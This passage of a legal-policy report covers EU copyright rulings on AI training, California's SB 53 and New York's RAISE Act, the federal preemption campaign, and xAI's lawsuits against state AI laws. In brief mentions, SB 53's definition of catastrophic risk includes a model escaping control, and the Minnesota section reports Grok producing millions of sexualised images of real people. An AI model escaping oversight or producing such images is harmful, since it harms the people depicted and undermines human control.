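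The Munich judges found that LAION's victory over Kneschke did not help OpenAI because that case concerned the preparation of a dataset. They reasoned that the exception for text and data mining covers copies a developer makes to analyse a text, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, since those do not serve the mining.

The Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported in 2023 that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google's chatbot Gemini later summarised the article for a user and invented details, including the size of a pool (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company sued in Budapest under an EU right that lets press publishers control online use of their publications. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether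 training on news articles needs permission, and whether the chatbot's answers do.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed that they refuse to answer the training questions. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He addressed the questions anyway, saying that training involves reproduction but that the mining exception generally permits it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the exception requires lawful access, so developers may not collect from pirate sites. On this reading the exception would not have protected Meta's and Anthropic's downloads from LibGen. Publishers can also opt out.

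Szpunar was stricter about answers that a chatbot writes from articles it has just retrieved. Anyone may repeat facts, but the chatbot's provider may infringe copyright if it gets around a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording and form so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible steps to prevent it. These proposals do not bind the Court, whose judges had begun deliberating, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

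Before the opinion, scholars disagreed about whether training copies anything in the legal sense. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that training as such is not reproduction. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) takes the opposite view. Under Szpunar's approach, this disagreement matters less in practice, because a developer that respects opt-outs and avoids pirate sites is usually safe either way.

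Other countries have drawn their exceptions differently:

| Place | Law | Does it allow commercial training? | Can owners opt out? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 directive | Yes | Yes, except against research bodies | Lawful access |
| Japan | Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019 | Yes | No statutory opt-out | The purpose is not to enjoy the work's expression, and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner |
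| Singapore | Sections 243 and 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 | Yes | No, not even by contract | Lawful access, and use of the copies only for analysis |
| UK | Section 29A of the 1988 Act, added in 2014 | No | No, not even by contract | Non-commercial research with lawful access |

In December 2024, the UK government proposed a copyright exception for commercial AI training, with an opt-out for rights holders. Musicians and writers strongly opposed it. Japan's law is looser than the EU's, but the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs advised in 2024 that the Japanese exception does not cover training intended to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

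### Training location as forum choice

Because a company can rent servers almost anywhere, it could in principle choose which country's copyright law applies to its training, much as it chooses a court. Commentators and governments often claim that labs do this. In its 2024 consultation, the UK government warned that uncertainty about copyright was undermining investment in AI. Labs do have an incentive to choose where they train. Stability and Meta both defeated training claims because they had trained outside the country where they were sued.

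But a legal advantage from training in a particular country does not prove that a lab chose the country for that reason. If copyright had decided where labs trained their models, they would have gone to Japan or Singapore, where statutes expressly allow commercial data mining. They trained mainly in the United States, where the law was unsettled and the possible damages were very large. None of the five frontier labs is publicly known to have moved training of its main models to a country with a friendlier statute. No internal document showing such a plan has become public either, although American plaintiffs have obtained many of the labs' messages.

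Chips, power and staff explain the pattern more simply than copyright law does. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked. A frontier training run needs at least tens of thousands of chips, at one site or a few connected ones, and hundreds of megawatts of electricity. xAI put its main cluster in a disused factory in Memphis and installed gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. OpenAI trains at a campus in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built one for Anthropic in Indiana. Google DeepMind is based in London but relies on Google's own chips, and Google has built most of its large data centres in the United States. DeepMind's case fits either explanation, since a British lab with Google's resources would have reason to train in America even if British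 copyright law were as permissive as Japan's.

Whether a lab moves training abroad also depends on the cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a training run costs $1 billion, that computing costs 20% more in a country with more favorable copyright law, and that training at home carries a 10% chance of a $1.5 billion copyright bill. Moving would cost an extra $200 million and save an expected $150 million, so the lab would stay. If the chance were 20%, the expected saving would be $300 million and moving would be worthwhile, unless the delay let a competitor release its model first. Training is much easier to move for small models. Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train, according to Stability AI's founder, and a developer working at that scale can choose a cloud region in another country.

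Labs do use geography as a defense once someone has sued them. OpenAI tried to move the Ontario case to the United States, and Meta asked the Canadian courts to apply the limits of Canadian law to copying in America. Both moves are easy to document and cost only legal fees. The rulings for Meta and Stability may also give companies a reason to keep even small training projects out of Britain and Canada. Training elsewhere still cannot protect a lab from every claim, because the Munich court based its ruling on what the model contained and what it produced for users in Germany.

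### The EU's rule for models trained elsewhere

The European Union has tried to stop companies from gaining an advantage in its market by training models abroad under laxer copyright rules. Article 53 of its AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 106, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, adds that this applies wherever the training took place. The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models sets out more specific commitments for meeting this requirement.

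The main objection is that copyright law is territorial. If a lab copies a book in Texas, American law determines whether the copying was lawful, even if the lab later sells the model in Paris. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, therefore sees a conflict between copyright law and an Act that applies to training elsewhere. He thinks the recital causes more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). A recital also cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. It is unclear, for example, whether a company may sell a model in Europe if it trained the model lawfully in Japan on works whose European owners had opted out.

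Defenders can answer that the Act regulates the sale of the model and leaves copying abroad to foreign law, much as a country can refuse imports from factories that ignore its safety rules. That is a reasonable reading, because Article 53 requires a policy and does not declare foreign training unlawful. This reading also limits what the rule can do for authors. The European Commission can fine a lab without an adequate policy, but an author whose book the lab copied in Texas would still have trouble suing over that copying in Europe.

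Even a legally doubtful rule may change what labs do. A lab that honoured opt-outs only in Europe would have to train a second model, so Bradford's theory predicts that, at least for future models, it will leave opted-out websites out of the training data and offer the same model to all its customers. If a lab has already trained a model, it may be cheaper to stay on the market and dispute the rule.

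The Court of Justice could clarify how far EU copyright reaches in *Like Company*, since *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) includes a section on training outside the EU. But Szpunar treats that question and the others about training as hypothetical, and he reserves the right to refine his views on them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, they will not answer the question about training abroad.

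## State AI safety laws and the federal campaign against them

State AI safety laws require labs to do new things, unlike copyright rulings, which make them pay for books they have already copied. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Since 2025, the White House, the Justice Department and members of Congress have been trying to remove many such laws. Labs therefore had to decide whether to build what the statutes required without knowing whether the requirements would last.

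### What the two laws require

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 put their report into law. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All five frontier labs pass that test, xAI through its affiliates. The text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to do the following:

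- Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the lab tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights.
- Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
- Publish a report no later than the release of each new model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
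- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from the lab's own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. For example, a lab has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury.

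SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about these risks, and it protects safety staff who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 that would have prohibited a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators negotiated some additions (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The changes cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely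 with California*).

The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and most of its publication duties. The two laws still differ in several ways:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe it happened |
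| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Not in the act |
| Power to add reporting duties | Very limited | Yes, for a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

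A lab can meet most requirements of both laws with one set of documents, and it can meet both incident deadlines by following New York's. The two statutes do not conflict in the strict sense, because a lab can obey both.

### The federal campaign

The first federal attempt to block state AI laws came in Congress, where the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders looked for another way to pass similar language that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025) argued that states led by both parties were trying to find the right balance, and cited laws in Utah and California. The annual defence bill, the most likely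 vehicle for the ban, passed without it.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains five main instructions to officials:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
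- Commerce was also to make states on the list ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

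The order criticises Colorado's AI law by name and does not mention SB 53. But SB 53 is a disclosure law, and the order tells the Commerce Department to list laws that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information.

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to all Department of Justice employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but the state rewrote its law before a court ruled. By late November, neither the Task Force nor the FTC had obtained a ruling that federal law displaces a state AI law, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

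The Commerce Department's list of state laws was due by 11 March 2026 but has not appeared. The delay has held up other parts of the order, because the FCC's 90-day period starts only when the list is published and the funding rule applies to states whose laws are on it. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft statement under which federal law would displace a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict.

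The administration has had more success with informal pressure on legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

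An executive order does not by itself displace state law under the Supremacy Clause. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that he could not override Texas's rules this way without authority from Congress.

The December order directs officials to use powers they have from other sources, and each of those powers has limits. The order does not itself purport to void any state law.

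To block a state law, the Task Force needs a judge to find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. One of its arguments is that state AI laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The argument is also harder to make against SB 53 because the law treats labs the same wherever they are based.

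The free speech argument is a more serious threat to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A lab could similarly argue that its view of catastrophic risk is an opinion the state may not force it to publish. California could answer that SB 53 mainly requires facts about safety testing and lets each lab write its own framework. No court has decided the question, and no lab is publicly known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

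The FTC and FCC have only the powers their statutes give them. An FTC policy statement is not a binding rule, and the FCC's powers concern communications networks rather than AI models. Cutting off a state's broadband money would pressure its legislators, but a lab there would still have to obey the state's AI law.

SB 53 therefore binds the labs until a court blocks it or Congress preempts it. By its own terms, the statute does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

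### The bills in Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking it to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and stop states from regulating AI development. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and no party has had that many recently.

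On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that she was moved by the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. The draft combined federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification with a clause blocking state regulation of AI developers for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

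Commentators disagreed about which state laws the clause would block. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt the frontier laws of California and New York and a new one in Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the frontier laws in place but preempt California's law on disclosing training data. A lab could not have based its plans on either reading. Even with a clear three-year ban, it would have had to prepare for state rules to return in 2029 or 2030.

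House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios (*What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

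On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would bar states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers the same subjects, so California's law would probably lose much of its force under the bill.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces full preemption with a floor, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted. New York's 72-hour deadline might still apply even if federal law allowed longer, and labs would continue to face different rules in different states. The summary does not settle who would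 decide which law is more protective.

The bill lapses when the old Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump can veto whatever passes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

### What the labs asked for and paid for

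The labs have lobbied in different directions. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium that June. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, although it said it would prefer a consistent federal approach (Shen and Lim, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*).

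In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom about the pending state bills, asking California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The EU code covers much the same ground as SB 53, so accepting it would have spared OpenAI duplicate paperwork without lowering the standard much. The federal agreements, however, were voluntary arrangements for testing models, with no duty to publish a framework and no penalties, so a lab could have used one to avoid most of what SB 53 requires.

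California granted a small part of this. The final law allows the state to accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. This option does not cover the rules on safety frameworks or model reports, and the EU code does not qualify as a substitute. OpenAI welcomed the signed law as a path towards harmony with federal rules.

Money for elections followed a similar division:

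- Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.
- Meta put about $65 million into its own political funds for state elections.
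- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Meta's $65 million is 65 times SB 53's maximum penalty, so companies spending on this scale are more likely to be worried about laws that legislators might pass next than about that penalty. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's funds had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI had decided few races.

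OpenAI's position was the least clear. The company spoke favourably of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, but its president, Greg Brockman, gave money to a fund that attacked the act's sponsor. The donations were his own, but a legislator deciding whether to propose a similar law would probably give more weight to them than to the company's statement.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

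In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would go far beyond SB 53. Frontier labs would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself and burden its competitors. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025 over its support for state laws. Amodei responded at the time that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

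That reply works better for small companies than for medium-sized ones. If complying with a strict law cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a lab that had just crossed the $500 million threshold but 0.1% for one with $10 billion, which would give established labs some protection from new rivals. The proposal would also bind Anthropic. A mandatory delay would hurt the lab with the strongest model most, and a government able to block training could block Anthropic's. Sacks's charge is stronger if Anthropic expects to lead for a long time, because a slower race would then help it keep its lead.

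The charge also does not settle whether the rules are good, because a rule that suits Anthropic may still reduce risk. The effect on competition is a reason to scrutinise the threshold and the cost of each duty.

### What the labs did while the laws were in doubt

Anthropic and xAI both published frameworks before they knew whether the Task Force would sue. Anthropic published its "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, eight days after the executive order, and xAI published a revised framework at the end of the month.

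The other three labs already had suitable policies. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, Google DeepMind its version in 2024, and Meta its own in early 2025. California's legislature found in the statute that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

Anthropic kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document, so it can set goals beyond what the law requires without risking a penalty for missing them. This separation also means that SB 53 enforces only the commitments a lab chooses to put in its compliance document, much as employers in Edelman's research defined for themselves what obeying discrimination law meant.

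The first public accusation of a breach came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

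OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and judged that this model lacked the second ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

The concession is of limited help to OpenAI because SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a lab made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. However, a court would have to decide what the framework meant, and ambiguity usually makes a breach harder to prove. California's attorney general is not publicly known to have brought a case over this release or any other. Labs also have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

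The penalty, at most $1 million, was tiny compared with the value of a flagship release. A lab facing a delay that would cost $50 million would save money by breaking its framework, though it might still comply if it feared the publicity or the effect on future laws.

### Whether the federal threat reduced compliance

The labs that prepared new documents did so after the executive order, and none is known to have stopped complying because the law might not survive. Under the economic model, this is because a firm weighs the money it might waste by complying against the penalties it might face by waiting. Suppose that adapting an existing policy to SB 53 costs $300,000 and that missing the deadline risks one maximum penalty of $1 million. The lab should then comply unless it thinks the law has less than about a 23% chance of surviving. With no federal statute imminent and the Task Force occupied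 with other matters, few lawyers would have put the chance that low.

Compliance took little effort because the law mostly required what labs already did, so their conduct is weak evidence of how they would treat a burdensome duty of doubtful validity. SB 53 did require more of some labs, mainly those that had published safety reports late or inconsistently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, and xAI took over a month to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. Since January 2026, either delay would be a violation. New York will add slightly to these requirements in 2027 with registration, fees and a shorter deadline.

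Under the law, incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state in confidence. California's first aggregated report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell whether the labs have reported anything.

The federal campaign has affected what states enact more clearly than what labs do. The best example is Utah's bill, which died after the administration intervened directly. The evidence is weaker for New York, where Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the softer text to pressure from the technology industry, and Hochul signed the law despite the order. Colorado's law comes closest to testing how labs respond to an expensive and legally doubtful duty, because it required much more of developers than a published policy. xAI sued there without waiting for the federal government to act.

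## xAI's lawsuits against Colorado, California and Minnesota

Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI filed three lawsuits against state AI laws, while the other frontier labs mostly lobbied over such laws and then complied with them. All three were pre-enforcement challenges, meaning they contested a law before the state had penalised anyone under it. Each named the state's attorney general as the defendant.

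| | California | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AB 2013 | SB 24-205 | H.F. 1606 |
| Main duty | Publish a summary of training data | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Do not let users undress real people in images |
| Signed | September 2024 | May 2024 | 7 May 2026 |
| xAI sued | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Effective date when xAI sued | 1 January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
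| Position in early December 2026 | In force, with xAI's appeal pending | Replaced by SB 26-189, due in January 2027 | On hold during xAI's appeal |

### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system that Californians can use. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law applies to models released since 2022, except those used only for security, aircraft operations or national defence.

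xAI asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rests on three constitutional claims, and Judge Jesus Bernal rejected all of them as grounds for an injunction on 4 March.

The first claim was compelled speech. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about facts, but the level of protection depends on the kind of speech. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. They apply an even more lenient test to some purely factual disclosures, mainly in advertising.

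xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the ruling against California's reporting rules for social media. It also argued that the exemptions for security and aircraft models favoured some viewpoints over others. Bernal found instead that the summaries help people choose between products on a market, so the law probably regulates commercial speech. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he then applied intermediate scrutiny and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. An injunction requires a likelihood. He left room for evidence that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

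That evidence may exist. xAI argues that buyers care how well a model performs, while competitors have the expertise to exploit details of its data. Authors and artists could also use the summaries but would learn only a little from them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might find a dataset's source and the dates of its collection, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

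xAI's second claim was that California was taking its trade secrets without payment. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Publication destroys a secret completely, xAI argued, and AB 2013 offers nothing in return. The company had begun building its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill.

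Bernal thought datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that, according to the order, the complaint conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and never alleged that xAI's were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI could fix this later by describing its data to the judge under seal. *Monsanto* is a further difficulty because the Court found no taking where the company had handed over data knowing that the government might disclose it. xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 after California had enacted AB 2013, so it could hardly have expected secrecy for those models.

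xAI's third claim was that the law was too vague to satisfy due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands. xAI said it could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal answered that the list of twelve topics gives reasonable guidance, and that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

He therefore did not have to weigh the rest of the four-part test. In the Ninth Circuit, losing a constitutional right usually counts as irreparable harm, so the likelihood of success tends to decide cases like this one.

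xAI had complied in part before any of this. On 30 December, the day after it sued, it posted what its motion calls a "high-level, limited disclosure" that revealed no trade secrets. The move helped xAI in one respect. California argued that the company had no standing to sue, but Bernal found a credible risk of enforcement because xAI clearly wished to disclose no more and the state would not rule out action against it. The same document later helped xAI's opponents. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a civil liberties group that filed a brief for California, argues that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

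Anthropic and OpenAI began complying without suing, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law. The practical difference between them and xAI may be small, because any lab could post a brief summary at little risk. AB 2013 sets no minimum length and no penalty of its own, although California's general law on unfair business practices probably applies. xAI went further than its rivals mainly by asking a court to confirm that the state could demand only a brief summary.

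The company appealed, calling Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied that the required summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). xAI made its case to the Ninth Circuit again on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

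If the judges apply strict scrutiny, the ruling could reach beyond training data and put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws much less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups opposing xAI, expects the courts to lean towards California.

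### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI used in high-stakes decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care, and would have required developers to assess and monitor their systems for bias (Mekelburg, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). Legislators tried to amend the law but agreed only to delay it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

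xAI again claimed compelled speech and vagueness, and added that Colorado was regulating companies in other states. Its speech claim was different in kind from the one in California. Instead of objecting to publishing facts, xAI argued that the state would change what its model says. The law would make it "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice, in the words of the complaint that Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes. This seems overstated for most of what Grok does, because the duty of care applied only to systems that make high-stakes decisions or substantially influence them.

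The fourth claim relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which makes it very hard for a state to treat people differently by race. SB 24-205 counted unlawful differences in outcomes between groups as discrimination even if nobody intended them, but it exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The challengers argue that such a law pushes developers to adjust results by race, and in only one direction. Colorado could answer that federal employment law has long covered unequal effects, and that checking a system for bias does not require favoring one race.

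Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department asked to join the case with a separate complaint that also alleged a violation of equal protection, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026). President Trump had criticised the Colorado law in an executive order four months earlier, and the intervention was his administration's first court action to limit state regulation of AI.

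No judge ruled on the arguments. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon replace the law. Four days later a magistrate judge shielded alleged violations from penalties and investigation until two weeks after a decision on the injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI got most of the benefit of an injunction with the state's consent and without showing that it would probably win. In May the legislature replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027. The claims against the old law no longer served a purpose, and xAI would have to direct any further challenge at the new one.

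The lawsuit was probably only one cause of the result. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law in 2024 with public reservations, businesses had lobbied against it ever since, and the 30 June deadline was already forcing legislators to act. The pause in enforcement is more clearly xAI's achievement, though an attorney general who expects a law to disappear within weeks gives up little by agreeing not to enforce it.

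### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

Minnesota's nudification ban followed a scandal over Grok. After X added a Grok-powered image-editing feature, one report estimated that the tool produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites that estimate in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) and reports that 197 legislators supported the ban and one opposed it.

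Under the ban, website operators, software developers and others may not let users create a realistic image that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person when the original photo did not. Each violation can cost up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

xAI did not defend undressing people without their consent, which its own rules prohibit. It objected to the reach of the law. The definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so the company said that pictures of shirtless men or swimwear could count. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* mentions its example of an AI picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. xAI also complained that a provider is liable even if a user gets around its safeguards. A business whose users made 100,000 such images would face $50 billion in penalties, by the company's calculation in TechSpot's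 *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*.

The state answered that xAI had challenged the whole statute rather than particular applications, and so had to show that the unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also argues that any free speech rights at stake belong to Grok's users. The state's response is stronger against a request to strike down the entire law than against a request to protect xAI's swimwear pictures.

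Judge Donovan Frank twice ruled against xAI without deciding the free-speech dispute. On 31 July he refused an emergency order because xAI had asked for it three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate" (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction because of the delay and because the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state.

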